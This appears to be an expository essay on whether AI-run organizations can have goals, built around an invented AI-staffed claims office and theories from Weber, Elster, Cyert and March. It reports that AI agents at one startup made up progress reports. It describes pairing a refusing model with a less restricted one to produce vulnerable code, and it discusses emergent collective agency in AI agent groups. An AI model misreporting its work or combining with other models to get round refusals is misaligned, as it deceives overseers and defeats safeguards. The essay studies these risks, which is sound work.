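# Whether AI-run organizations have goals of their own

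## What it means to say that an AI-run organization has a goal

People routinely describe organizations as if they wanted things. They say that a bank is trying to win back customers, for example, without asking who inside the bank is trying. People now speak the same way about AI-run organizations, in which AI agents do most of the work and make most of the decisions, with or without humans directing them from the top. An AI agent is a language model that someone has given a role, tools and a task, and that can act over many steps. An organization's members are the people and AI agents that work inside it. Some AI safety researchers warn that an AI-run organization could come to pursue goals that none of its members has. Critics reply that only individuals, or alliances among them, have goals, and that the warning mistakes a manner of speaking for a fact.

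An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. An insurer opens a claims office where AI agents handle every claim, and the insurer's managers tell the office to settle valid claims promptly. Intake agents collect the documents, assessors decide whether each claim is valid, and payment agents release the money. The managers score intake agents on how many files are complete, assessors on their error rate, and payment agents on how little they pay out. All the agents keep notes on what went well and consult them before the next file. At first the office sends back 10 percent of claims with a request for more documents, but a year later it sends back 35 percent. Some claimants give up, and the insurer pays out less than before.

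Observers say that the office is trying to avoid paying, but nobody told any agent to delay. An intake agent gets a more complete file by asking for one more receipt, an assessor avoids a wrong decision for now by returning a doubtful claim, and a payment agent postpones a payment by querying an invoice. Each request makes sense given how the agent that sends it is scored, and no instruction or note contains a plan to wear claimants down.

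### Goal attribution, reification and drift

The observers have made a goal attribution, which means they have explained or predicted what something does by saying what it is trying to bring about. This goes further than reporting an effect. We can check the accounts to confirm that "the office pays out less than it did." "The office sends files back in order to pay less" adds that the saving is the reason the files go back, which also affects what we expect the office to do next. Suppose the managers allow only one request for documents per claim. Someone who accepts the attribution will expect the delay to return in another form, perhaps as slower replies or more refusals. Someone who thinks that each desk is concerned only with its own score has less reason to expect this, but still has some, because the scores continue to push the desks in the same direction.

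Reification is the mistake of treating an abstraction or a pattern as a thing with powers of its own. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave the best-known description of it in *Science and the Modern World* (1925), where he called it the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness". He applied the idea to physics. Scientists had found it useful to think of a piece of matter as being at one place at one time, unrelated to anything elsewhere, and he thought they had then mistaken this abstraction for what nature is made of. He accepted the use of abstractions as long as people remembered that they were abstractions.

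An observer of the claims office might make this mistake by saying that so many files go back because the office is reluctant to pay. If "reluctance" is just a name for the fact that files go back, the explanation is circular. If it names a further force at work alongside the agents, the observer should be able to say where that force is and how it moves an intake agent to ask for a receipt. This is a serious difficulty, but critics can also make the charge too easily. An observer can say that the office has a backlog, or that it owes a claimant money, without reifying anything. Talk of the office's goal is a mistake of Whitehead's kind only if the goal is an abstraction that observers have taken for a cause, which is the point in dispute.

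Drift is a lasting movement of an organization's conduct away from what the humans who direct it want. A bad week is too short to count. The rise from 10 to 35 percent is not necessarily drift either, because the managers might want that much extra paperwork after a wave of fraud. If the managers privately welcome the savings, the office has not drifted from what they want, even if it has departed from their written instruction, and the claimants' complaint is against the managers. Because this definition does not refer to any goal of the organization, two people can agree that the claims office has drifted, and by how much, but disagree about whether it was trying to do anything.

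### Four separate questions

The observers' remark can prompt at least four questions, and arguments about AI-run organizations often slide from one to another.

- Does the organization exist?
- Does it have goals?
- Does speaking of its goals help anyone to predict what it will do?
- Can anyone hold it responsible?

Few people would deny that the claims office exists, since it has a budget, a task and an address for complaints. A strict individualist may add that "the office" is shorthand for some agents, some managers and the way they are connected, and can still use the word. Either way, the office's existence does not show that it has goals, because some things that exist, such as traffic jams, have none.

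It also seems that attributing a goal to something can help predict its behavior even if it has no goal. A gardener can predict quite well how ivy will grow by saying that it is trying to reach the light, but probably wouldn't, if pressed, say that the ivy has an aim. Conversely, an organization could pursue a goal so incompetently that knowing the goal would barely help an outsider predict what it will do. On one respectable view, these cases are not real exceptions, because having a goal just is being reliably predictable as a goal-seeker. But that view needs an argument, since it does not follow from the fact that talking about goals is useful.

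Whether an organization is responsible for harm is also a separate question from whether it has goals. Courts fine companies and order them to pay damages without first deciding whether a company has desires, and a cat has goals but isn't legally responsible for what it does. Responsibility is less settled when AI agents do the work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists moral and legal responsibility for harms that no single AI system causes among the problems on which researchers need help from other disciplines.

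Confusing these questions leads to two opposite mistakes. One is to move from "it would be wise to expect more delays" to "the office wants delays", and then to "the office is to blame", which overlooks the managers who chose the scores. The other is to move from "the office has no goals of its own" to "there is nothing at the level of the office worth watching". A critic who does this can miss a rise in delays that wouldn't stand out in any single agent's record.

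### The warning about emergent collective agents

The central claim in the dispute is that a group of AI agents could have goals that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues, more than forty researchers writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warn that such groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, see a danger that several simple agents could "inadvertently form" a larger one that nobody set out to build, with abilities and goals that none of them has alone.

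Both statements mention capabilities alongside goals, but the evidence for group capabilities is much stronger than the evidence for group goals. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Jones and others in which a person combined a powerful model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that has fewer restrictions. When the task was to generate vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, while the two together succeeded 43 percent of the time. This shows that a group of models can be more capable than its members, but the person supplied the goal, so it doesn't show that a group can acquire a goal that nobody gave it.

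The standard illustration of a collective goal is a termite colony. It would be odd to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony predicts the colony's behavior very well. Hammond and colleagues add a hypothetical case much closer to the claims office. A group of moderation bots on a social network might steadily shift users' political views, although the bots' programmers told each one only to increase engagement or to filter out unwanted content. Hammond and colleagues say only that such a combination may act as a "(seemingly)" goal-directed collective.

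This position is harder to dismiss than the phrase "goals of its own" suggests, for two reasons. First, its proponents follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals to a system only when doing so is useful for prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues have since turned this idea into a formal test. They also grant that everyday statements about what a country wants or what strategy a company pursues are usually approximations, but defend them as helpful. Second, Hammond and colleagues take a group's goals to supervene on its members' objectives, which means that nothing can differ at the level of the group unless the members or their arrangement also differ. On this view, a termite colony can have goals without any extra force acting on the termites. A critic who accuses the view of reification has to show that it makes this mistake even though it ties a group's goals to its members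 in this way.

It is unclear whether the claims office would qualify. Hammond and colleagues call a behaviour emergent when a whole made of interacting parts exhibits it but no part does so on its own, and they exclude mere accumulation. The 35 percent return rate might be mere accumulation, with intake and the assessors each sending back more files. The case would be stronger if the office did something that no single desk does, such as keeping the overall delay steady by moving it from one desk to another whenever a manager closes off a route. We can't tell from the example whether this happens. Most real observers couldn't tell either, because they would have a trend but no experiment.

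In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) argue that agency can arise at the level of a whole system from the interactions of much simpler agents, humans and their surroundings. They define a system as having functional agency if it generates actions toward an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes so as to keep up its performance. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it follows fixed thresholds and cannot adapt. Functional agency is autonomy about means, which they distinguish from the stronger condition of autonomy about ends, in which a system generates its own goals. An office that found unforeseen ways to settle claims promptly would show autonomy about means. Avoiding payment would be a new end, and the warning is alarming because of this stronger kind of autonomy.

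Jørgensen and colleagues cite Drexler (2019), *Reframing Superintelligence*, for the warning, but the citation reflects only part of that work. Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, and he did caution that coupled services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". Most of his discussion, though, criticizes the habit of treating a system of AI agents as one agent. He points out that there is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into one set, and that rational agents acting together need not maximize anything. Designers can deliberately set agents against each other, with one proposing and another criticizing. An outsider can also choose to deal with one agent and not its competitor, but a model that contains only a single entity leaves out that choice.

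These points are a strong objection to the assumption that a group of AI agents must amount to a single agent, but a weaker objection to the claim that a group sometimes does. A customer can also approach a company's sales desk and complaints desk separately, yet people still find it informative to say what the company's goal is.

Drexler's idea of tropisms also fits the claims office rather well. In botany a tropism is growth toward light or water, and Drexler uses the word for tendencies of a whole system that arise from local incentives without a plan. Software that provides a useful service, for example, tends to be kept, though it has no aim of survival. He argues that seeing a will in such tendencies is like attributing one to an ecosystem or an economy, "a potentially useful perspective that does not reflect an equivalence". On this account, the office's tendency not to pay is a tropism.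 Hammond and colleagues could accept every fact in that description and still say that the office has a goal, provided that saying so helps predict its behavior well. The disagreement is over whether useful prediction is enough to say that it has one.

Hammond and colleagues, who are among the proponents, call the discussion of emergent phenomena among advanced AI agents "necessarily quite speculative" and note that their section on emergent agency is the only one in the report without a case study. They cite a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central coordination. But as of February 2025, they knew of no example of collective agency among agents that run on language models, or in any system that posed an obvious risk.

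At that time groups of advanced AI agents were still rare. By the middle of 2026 they were common as teams inside ordinary firms. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments comparing such teams with single agents, lists research tools, software engineering, data analytics and customer service among their uses. Organizations staffed almost entirely by AI agents are still few and small in published accounts. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, where agents hold nearly every post under the journalist Evan Ratliff and an AI co-chief executive. The agents have made up progress reports, and by May 2026 the company had an app with some users and no revenue. Anyone can attempt something similar with Paperclip, open-source software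 that arranges AI agents into a company with an organization chart, goals, budgets and approval gates, although *Paperclip AI Review 2026* (Ganglani, 2026) concludes that such a company still needs a human. Commercially more solid cases combine people and agents. Mint's *These AI-native companies have tiny staffs and fewer bosses* profiles Pointhound, a travel-booking company with four full-time employees, a fleet of agents and 750,000 users in a year. Mint's *AI isn't just another tech revolution* describes a café in which an AI agent called Mona supervises hiring, scheduling and stock while people make the coffee. The invented claims office goes further than all of these, with agents at every desk and managers who only set the scores.

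## The objection that only individuals have goals

Critics who say that only individuals have goals draw on methodological individualism, the view that social scientists must explain social events by the actions, beliefs and aims of individuals. The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the name in 1908, and the sociologist Max Weber set out the doctrine in *Economy and Society* (1922).

Weber accepted everyday talk of companies that make plans or suffer losses, but he asked sociologists to treat companies, states and associations as "solely the resultants and modes of organization of the particular acts of individual persons". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* traces this rule to his idea of what it takes to understand conduct. Coughing is behavior, but apologizing for the cough is an action, because the person has a motive that someone else can grasp.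 Weber thought that only individuals have such motives, so a sociologist explaining a large-scale event must eventually refer to the motives of individuals. In the claims office, the rise in returned files is puzzling until we learn that an intake agent scores better when a file is complete. Weber was writing about people, however, and whether an AI agent has motives in his sense is a separate question.

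The economist Friedrich Hayek showed how much this approach can explain when nobody has planned the result. Someone walking through a wood picks the easiest route and flattens a little undergrowth. This makes the route slightly easier for the next walker, who takes it too, and in time a path forms. The claims agents' notes could work in the same way. When an agent asks for one more receipt and records that this went well, the same request becomes a little more likely on the next file. Neither explanation requires the wood or the office to have a goal.

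Karl Popper and his student J. W. N. Watkins made the doctrine stricter. *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered* (Lukes 1968), a critique of the doctrine, quotes Popper's demand that we "never be satisfied by an explanation in terms of so-called 'collectives'". Watkins distinguished "half-way" explanations, such as explaining inflation by full employment, from "rock-bottom" ones, which deduce the large-scale event from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals. He accepted that half-way explanations could be true, and he allowed rock-bottom ones to refer to anonymous individuals with typical dispositions.

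Economists applied similar thinking to firms. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) hold that a firm is not an individual. Gindis, in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, gives their definition as "a legal fiction which serves as a nexus for contracts between individuals". On this account, a firm behaves much like a market. The price of wheat results from many trades between people with opposed aims, and nobody infers that the wheat market wants a high price. Jensen and Meckling thought people often make this mistake about firms.

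The comparison fits the claims office in one way. Payment agents gain from low payouts and intake agents gain from complete files, and 35 percent may simply be where these incentives balance. But unlike wheat traders, the agents have a common boss. The insurer's managers set up the office for a purpose and chose every score. The agents work under instructions, permissions and scores that managers impose, not contracts they negotiate with the insurer, which leaves less room for a market-like balance among independent parties.

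### Three claims about individuals

Lukes complained that writers on individualism conflate several claims, three of which matter here. The first, about existence, is that the social world contains only individuals and their relations. The second is about explanation. Weber and Watkins claimed that an account of a social event is unfinished until it reaches what individuals do and why. The third, about meaning, is that we can translate any statement about a group into statements about its members without losing anything. I. C. Jarvie took this view when he wrote that "army" is merely the plural of "soldier".

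Lukes thought that the claim about existence was false on several readings. If it means that we can observe only individuals, it is false because we can watch a court's procedure but cannot see a criminal's motives. Similarly, the claims office's records include its return rate but not an assessor's aim. If the claim means that individuals are what they are independently of groups, it is false because there are no soldiers without armies. A more careful version holds that facts about individuals fix all social facts, which is close to the supervenience that Hammond and colleagues accept. *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* describes this version as "almost universally accepted", but argues that it is false unless it is weakened to the claim that everything is physical.

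The accusation of reification is that the observers have mistaken an abstraction for a cause. It therefore depends on the claim about explanation, which says that the real explanation of a group's conduct always lies with individuals and that a group's goal never explains anything. The claim about existence isn't enough, because people who attribute goals to groups can agree that the office consists only of agents, managers and their arrangement, and still think that the goal of the whole arrangement explains what it does. The claim about meaning isn't enough either. If "the office is trying to avoid paying" translates into statements about agents, it is harmless shorthand, and true whenever those statements are true. If it doesn't translate, this shows only that the two ways of talking differ in meaning.

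Weber favored explanations in terms of individuals because we can understand individuals' actions through their motives. Popper gave up this reason. He held that social and natural scientists alike look for causes and test predictions, and that understanding has no special role. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this leaves no obvious reason to prefer causes that involve individuals.

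The objection also leaves open why explanations should stop at individuals. According to much-debated data, stepparents kill young children in their care far more often than biological parents do. Almost everyone who looks after children feels anger and frustration at times, so these motives don't explain the difference. It may come from biases that operate below the level of intentions. By the same reasoning, a researcher could call an intake agent's aim a half-way explanation and ask for the computations inside the language model. Weber could answer that explaining actions by motives gives a kind of understanding that computations don't, but it is harder to see what Popper could answer.

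### Reading a purpose from an effect

The philosopher Jon Elster made a narrower argument that deserves serious attention even from people who reject individualism as a general rule. Marxists had explained many events as serving the interests of capital, and Elster objected that such explanations "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor". An event can benefit someone without happening for that reason. Roadworks may send extra customers to a café on the diversion, but the café's profits don't explain the roadworks. To conclude that a benefit was the purpose, we need evidence that someone aimed at it.

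Elster criticized the claim that capitalists maintain a "reserve army of the unemployed" to keep wages low. An employer who turns away a profitable worker loses that profit, while rival firms get most of the benefit of lower wages. Each employer therefore has reason to keep hiring, even if employers as a class would gain if they all held back. Likewise, low payouts in the claims office do not improve an intake agent's score. Explaining the agent's requests by the office's interest in saving money leaves out why the agent would serve that interest.

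Coordinated behavior can also mislead observers into seeing a shared goal. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, follows the psychologist Michael Tomasello in denying that chimpanzees have one when they hunt monkeys together. Each chimpanzee wants the monkey for itself, and after a catch each tries to grab all of it, with the strongest usually getting the most. Human hunters who set out together after an antelope do have a common goal, but Spiegel takes this to mean that individuals have synchronized their intentions. She sees no need to treat the group as an additional agent with its own intention.

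The chimpanzee example also suggests a way to check whether a group has a goal. The hunt fits both interpretations, but the scramble afterwards is hard to reconcile with a shared goal. An observer of the claims office could look for files where improving an agent's score and saving the insurer money would require different actions. If intake agents ask for another receipt even when a file is complete, their scores don't explain the request, but if they stop asking once it is complete, their scores explain their behavior without any mention of the savings.

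### Elster's conditions for a functional explanation

Benefits do sometimes explain the practices that produce them, even when nobody aims at them. A functional explanation accounts for the persistence of a practice by its effects, and Elster set out conditions for a valid one in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). A benefit explains a practice if:

1. the benefit is an effect of the practice;
2. it is good for some group;
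3. the people who carry on the practice do not intend it;
4. the group that benefits does not recognize it, or at least does not recognize that the practice produces it;
5. the benefit sustains the practice through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group.

Functional explanations differ from ordinary ones in requiring that nobody intend or recognize the benefit. If people keep up a practice because they know and want its benefit, their intentions explain it. The feedback loop is the most important requirement because it supplies a cause, which pointing to a benefit does not.

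Suppose the practice is sending files back, the benefit is lower payouts, and the group that benefits is the insurer. Sending files back probably did lower payouts, since some claimants gave up, but we would have to rule out other causes, such as a mild winter with fewer accidents. The insurer benefits as long as the savings exceed the cost of complaints and lost customers. Intake agents and assessors don't intend to save money, but this is less clear for payment agents, which query invoices to postpone payments. Whether the insurer recognizes the benefit depends on its managers. If they have seen that delays save money and leave the scores alone for that reason, their wishes explain the delays, and we don't need a functional explanation.

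As it stands, the example has a feedback loop, because the office's agents consult notes on what went well, but it isn't the right one. For an intake agent, what went well was a file becoming complete. That would keep the requests coming whether or not the insurer saved anything, so the savings are a by-product. At the payment desk, low payouts do encourage further queries, but through that desk's own score.

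But the loop would be easy to complete. Suppose the insurer runs twenty such offices and every quarter copies the notes from the five with the lowest costs into all the others, without asking why their costs are low. Notes that encourage extra requests will then spread because they save money, even though no agent or manager intends any delay. G. A. Cohen made a similar point in reply to Elster, arguing that defenders of functional explanations can fill in the missing mechanism with either somebody's intentions or Darwinian selection.

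If managers allow only one request for documents per claim, other practices that lower payouts, such as slower replies or more refusals, are likely to spread next, because the insurer will still be copying the cheapest offices. The insurer could test for this loop by choosing at random which offices' notes to copy. If the return rate then stops climbing, the savings were probably causing the rise.

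Even then, we wouldn't have shown that the offices have a goal. Natural selection explains a moth's camouflage by its benefits, without implying that the species was trying to hide. An individualist can accept that delays spread because they save money and still deny that any office wants to save it. But the individualist can't then assume that a group's conduct will track a benefit only when some member is aiming at it.

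### Describing individuals without their institutions

Lukes's main objection to individualism is that we often can't describe individuals without mentioning institutions. He arranges descriptions of people on a scale that runs from genes and brain states, through aggression and gratification, then cooperation and power, to acts such as voting or cashing a cheque, which presuppose particular institutions. If individualists exclude such acts from explanations, they rule out most of the explanations people accept in everyday life and in social science. If they include them, Lukes thinks the doctrine becomes pointless, because the institutions have "merely been swept under the carpet".

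Lukes borrows an example from Maurice Mandelbaum. A Martian sees one man mark a piece of paper that another has handed him through iron bars, and doesn't understand what is happening until someone explains that a bank teller is certifying a withdrawal slip. We have the same difficulty describing the AI agents in the claims office. We could describe an assessor as a network that turns one string of text into another, but we would leave out the fact that it had returned a doubtful claim. To include that, we have to mention claims, policies and an insurer.

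Individualists reply that this objection applies only to a cruder doctrine, such as Thomas Hobbes's proposal to consider people as if they had sprung up like mushrooms, with no ties to one another. Weber's version allows that human psychology may be thoroughly social. *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*, by Lukes, Bulle and Di Iorio, discusses the reply that individualism has always allowed terms for institutions. Many individualists also count roles and norms as properties of individuals, reasoning that individuals fill the roles and hold the beliefs about what people should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* notes that their opponents classify roles and norms as social, so the two sides often talk past each other.

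This reply seems to succeed, but it makes the doctrine much weaker. An individualist who includes roles, scores and reporting lines in the description of each agent can't object when someone explains the delays by the way managers organized the office. A review of Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a version of individualism so permissive that it allows for group agents, provided that they contain no mysterious ingredient beyond their members. Lukes's objection doesn't support group goals either, because it shows only that we need to mention the bank to understand what the teller is doing, not that the bank wants anything.

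### One pattern from many different acts

Harold Kincaid and R. Keith Sawyer also defend social explanations, but by arguing that many different sets of individual acts can produce the same social pattern. Philosophers call this multiple realization. Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims and returns 350. The intake agents might return 250, the assessors 70 and the payment agents 30, or the assessors might return 300 and the other desks 50 between them. If claimants give up because their papers keep coming back, whichever desk returns them, the overall return rate explains the fall in payouts in both cases. Listing every possible combination of individual acts would obscure what the combinations have in common. According to *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, philosophers of social science generally accept that, because of multiple realization, individualism about what exists does not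 imply individualism about explanation.

The American crime rate may be a real example. Violent crime fell sharply in the 1990s, and by similar amounts in New York and San Francisco, although the two cities policed very differently. If the whole decline turned out to be due to a fall in the number of young men, criminologists would have learned something important, even if they knew nothing about what went through any criminal's mind.

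Some individualists reply with what philosophers call the exclusion argument, on which the underlying acts already cause whatever we might attribute to the overall rate. In any actual office, particular agents return particular files to particular claimants, and the rate has no further effect. But this argument seems to prove too much. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's aims would have no effects beyond those of the computations inside its language model, and a person's aims would have none beyond those of the brain, but individualists need those aims in their own explanations.

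A better reply draws on Watkins's point that the individuals in an explanation can be anonymous. It's enough to say that agents tend to return files when this helps their scores and that claimants tend to tire of repeated requests, without listing the combinations. This covers every way of reaching 350 returned claims and explains why the pattern occurs. The reply is convincing for the claims office because similar incentives apply at every desk, but it is less convincing for crime, where there may be no typical motive to cite.

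List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, propose a reconciliation in which researchers choose between individual and group explanations case by case. They agree with individualists that political events result from individual attitudes and behavior. But when a social regularity would persist even if the individual acts producing it changed, they think researchers need a group-level explanation. In other cases, an explanation in terms of individuals can be enough. They give examples from research on ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations.

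Managers of an AI-run organization could apply this criterion by experiment, which political scientists can rarely do. They could replace the model behind the assessors, erase the agents' notes or move agents between desks, then check whether the return rate goes back to 35 percent. If changing one desk lowers the rate permanently, that desk probably explains the rate. If the rate goes back to 35 percent after every change, someone who examined the desks one at a time would probably miss the cause.

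An individualist could accept this result and ask why the rate recovers. If it recovers because the managers never changed the scores, then the group-level explanation is incomplete, and a fuller one would include people's decisions. List and Spiekermann could answer that the incomplete explanation still identifies what stays the same while the agents' behavior varies, which may be all a manager needs to fix the problem. But a robust pattern is not necessarily a goal. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whichever way we push it, and we don't think it is trying to get there. List and Spiekermann's criterion can justify explaining events by facts about the office as a whole, but showing that one of those facts is a goal would take a separate argument.

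## Cyert and March's account of firms as coalitions

The economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March, both at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, also denied that groups have goals, but they did so while trying to predict how real firms set prices and output. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they wrote: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, lists this sentence first among the ideas behind Cyert and March's political view of organizations.

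The sentence comes at the start of the chapter "Organizational Goals" and states half of a problem. The other half is that explaining a firm's decisions seems to require something that does for the firm what goals do for a person. Economists usually treated the firm as a single decision-maker that maximizes profit. Cyert and March thought this ignored the conflicts inside firms, and they looked for a substitute that people with conflicting aims could produce by bargaining.

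### Bargaining over what the firm will do

In Cyert and March's theory, a firm is a coalition of participants, including managers, workers, stockholders and suppliers, who have conflicting aims and bargain over what the firm will do. Herbert Simon, a colleague at Carnegie, had already explained why such people stay together. As *Decision making in Economics* (2020) summarizes his account, an organization offers its participants inducements, such as wages, in return for contributions, such as work. The classical theory of the firm gives all the profit to the owners, but Simon left room for the other participants to bargain for a share. In his account, a firm could survive by making some profit, even if it could have made more.

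Cyert and March added that participants bargain over policy as well as money. A side payment is something one member of an alliance gives another in return for support, such as cash, authority, personal treatment or a promise about what the organization will do. In Gibbons's example, a business school dean wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. Handing out cash instead would not have changed the school's direction. Because such promises change what the organization does, Cyert and March called side payments "the central process of goal specification". Gibbons thinks organizations rely on these promises because their members often can't write enforceable contracts about future decisions.

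The scores in the claims office could have come from a bargain like this among the insurer's managers. Suppose the finance director wanted lower payouts, the legal department wanted fewer wrong decisions, and the fraud team wanted complete paperwork. Each got a score for that goal at one of the desks. The head of customer service wanted quick settlements but got only the instruction to settle valid claims promptly. None of these managers wanted delay. The AI agents took no part in the bargain, so the example works even if they have no interests.

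A bargain of this kind leaves a firm with a list of requirements instead of a single quantity to maximize. Cyert and March treated each requirement as a constraint, a level that an acceptable decision has to reach. For decisions about price and output, they listed goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Augier's *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School* quotes their description of goals as the result of a "continuous bargaining-learning process", which won't necessarily make the goals consistent. Participants extract promises at different times, and budgets and job descriptions keep old promises in force after people have forgotten why they made them.

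### How firms work despite unresolved conflict

Cyert and March argued that most firms with inconsistent goals avoid constant argument by reaching a "quasi-resolution of conflict", in which work continues although the participants still disagree. They described several devices that make this possible.

Local rationality means that each department deals with a small set of problems and makes decisions that are sensible given its own task. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, describes Joseph and Wilson's study of Motorola. The corporate office and a new division saw a new technology as an opportunity, but an established division saw it as a threat. The conflict led the company to separate the units. Each could then concentrate on its own technology, although they still competed for similar customers.

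Departments can also coexist more easily if they look for decisions that are good enough. If a sales department wants the largest possible stock of goods and a finance department wants the smallest, they can't both get what they want. But if sales needs enough stock to fill 95 percent of orders and finance needs storage costs to stay below a limit, many stock levels may satisfy both. Cyert and March called such requirements acceptable-level decision rules.

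When no decision satisfies everyone, a firm may attend to its goals one at a time. Cyert and March gave the example of a firm under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy customers. It may do one for a while and then the other, without anyone deciding how to trade them off. Managers turn to whichever goal the firm seems to be falling short of, and move on when results are acceptable again.

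Finally, firms have slack, which is resources beyond what they need to keep running and to keep their participants from leaving. In good years, departments accumulate staff and budgets they could manage without, so projects with different aims can continue side by side. In bad years, the firm can use up some of this surplus before it has to break a promise. Cyert and March did not think anyone created slack with "conscious intent". Slack reduces the number of conflicts managers have to settle, although economists often regard it as waste.

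The desks in the claims office use these devices too. Each desk works on its own score, and no desk has to weigh complete paperwork against quick settlement. The spare resource that prevents open conflict is mostly time, since every desk can score well this month if claimants wait longer. The managers may not notice the conflict until they have to deal with complaints.

### How rising targets could produce the delay

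For a constraint to guide decisions, someone has to decide what level is good enough. Cyert and March used the psychological idea of an aspiration level, a target that counts as good enough and shifts with experience. They proposed that a firm's target in one period depends on its target in the previous period, its own results in that period and the results of comparable firms. They wrote the rule as a weighted average:

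*new target = a × last target + b × own last result + c × comparable firms' last result*, where *a + b + c = 1*

A firm with a large *a* changes its targets slowly. One with a large *b* bases them mostly on its own past performance, and one with a large *c* bases them mostly on the performance of other firms.

Suppose the insurer's managers use this rule to set a quarterly target for the percentage of files that intake agents complete. Last quarter's target was 80 percent, the office achieved 90 percent, and the insurer's other offices averaged 85 percent. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new target is (0.5 × 80) + (0.3 × 90) + (0.2 × 85) = 84 percent.

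Targets can level off under this rule. If the office stays at 90 percent and the others stay at 85, the target rises to 86, then 87, and gradually approaches 88. The intake agents would already be above the target, so they would have no reason to ask claimants for more documents.

But suppose the agents at every office try to finish 4 points above target, to be safe. The next target is the average of the old target and a figure 4 points higher, so it rises by 2 points every quarter. A target of 84 becomes 92 after a year. Intake agents can keep ahead of it only by asking for more documents, so they send more files back. The managers may think they are just asking each office to keep up with recent results. The instruction to settle claims promptly has no target attached, so no missed target can alert them to the delay.

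Cyert and March's discussion of information suggests another way delay could grow. They expected a firm's departments to influence decisions by biasing the information they pass on, and the recipients to allow for this bias. An intake agent that needs completed files might mark a doubtful file as complete. Once assessors have seen a few such files, they may start checking everything and asking for documents the claimant has already sent. If intake agents respond by asking for extra proof at the start, claimants have to deal with both desks' precautions.

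Targets don't always rise steadily. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) simulates managers who look for acceptable solutions and whose tasks affect one another, so a change by one manager can damage another's results. The managers kept searching for new solutions, and their aspiration levels went up and down. A steady rise from 10 to 35 percent probably needs some pressure in the same direction at most desks, such as the safety margin in the example.

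The insurer could test this explanation by freezing every target for a few quarters. If rising targets caused the delay, the return rate should level off soon afterwards. If it kept rising, the office might have a goal of avoiding payment, but the insurer would first need to rule out the simpler possibility that the agents are ignoring the targets and getting the highest scores they can. In that case, Cyert and March's assumption that decision-makers settle for an acceptable result would be wrong for this office.

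### Whether a coalition can have goals

Cyert and March's sentence about collectivities applies to coalitions too, because a coalition is a collectivity of people. Some people take the theory to show that coalitions have goals but firms don't, which contradicts that sentence. This reading also contradicts the theory's claim that the firm is a coalition, since the firm would then have any goal the coalition has.

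The popular version is easier to defend for small alliances inside a firm. If the finance director and two regional managers all want lower payouts and agree to press for them together, it seems harmless to say that their alliance has that goal. This is shorthand for saying that each of them has the aim and they have agreed to pursue it. But the members of many coalitions commit to the same plan without sharing an aim. In the business school, one professor might vote for the dean's plan because she teaches strategy, and another because the dean has promised him a new laboratory.

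Cyert and March thought that a business firm was usually a coalition "without a generally shared, consistent set of goals". On their view, a firm can have goals if a joint commitment is enough for a coalition to have them, but not if a goal requires something more, such as a desire that the group itself has. A critic can therefore attribute goals to alliances and deny them to firms only where the alliance's members share an aim and the firm's participants do not.

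Cyert and March recognized the difficulty, and called the ideas of an organization goal and of an organization as a coalition "implicitly contradictory" (quoted in Csaszar and Eklund, 2026, *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*). Yet they continue to speak of organizational goals throughout their book. The most charitable reading is that the phrase refers to the constraints that participants have bargained for, and that the famous sentence denies only that the firm wants anything beyond them. On this reading, an individualist can quote the sentence against the idea that a firm has desires of its own, but can't use the book to show that talk of organizational goals is a mistake.

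In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Simon worried that the phrase "organizational goal" could lead people to treat an organization as something that exists apart from its members, but he didn't think a list of the members' personal motives should replace it. He argued that a decision usually has to satisfy several requirements, and that calling one of them "the goal" is often arbitrary. An insurer might settle claims as fast as possible while keeping payouts below a limit, or keep payouts as low as possible while settling every claim within thirty days. Speed is the goal in the first description and a constraint in the second, but speed and payouts both shape the insurer's decisions in either case.

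Simon also separated the requirements of a role from a person's motives for filling it. A clerk may take a job to pay the rent, but the rent has no place in the clerk's decisions about which claims are valid. Simon used "organizational goal" mainly for the requirements of roles near the top of an organization. These requirements affect decisions only through the people in the roles, so the organization doesn't need a mind of its own. They can also stay the same when one person replaces another.

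Simon's position gives a fairly definite answer about the claims office, based on the requirements its managers and agents use to make decisions. Low payouts are one such requirement, at least at the payment desk, and would be a goal of the office if the managers also used them to decide how to run it. Delay isn't a requirement at any desk, so it isn't a goal of the office, even if those requirements predictably cause it. This is a weaker kind of group goal than the warning about AI-run organizations describes, because someone in the organization must already be working to the requirement. Simon's position also leaves a difficult case, in which the notes that agents pass to one another gradually change what their roles require without anyone approving the change.

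### Calculating an organization's preferences

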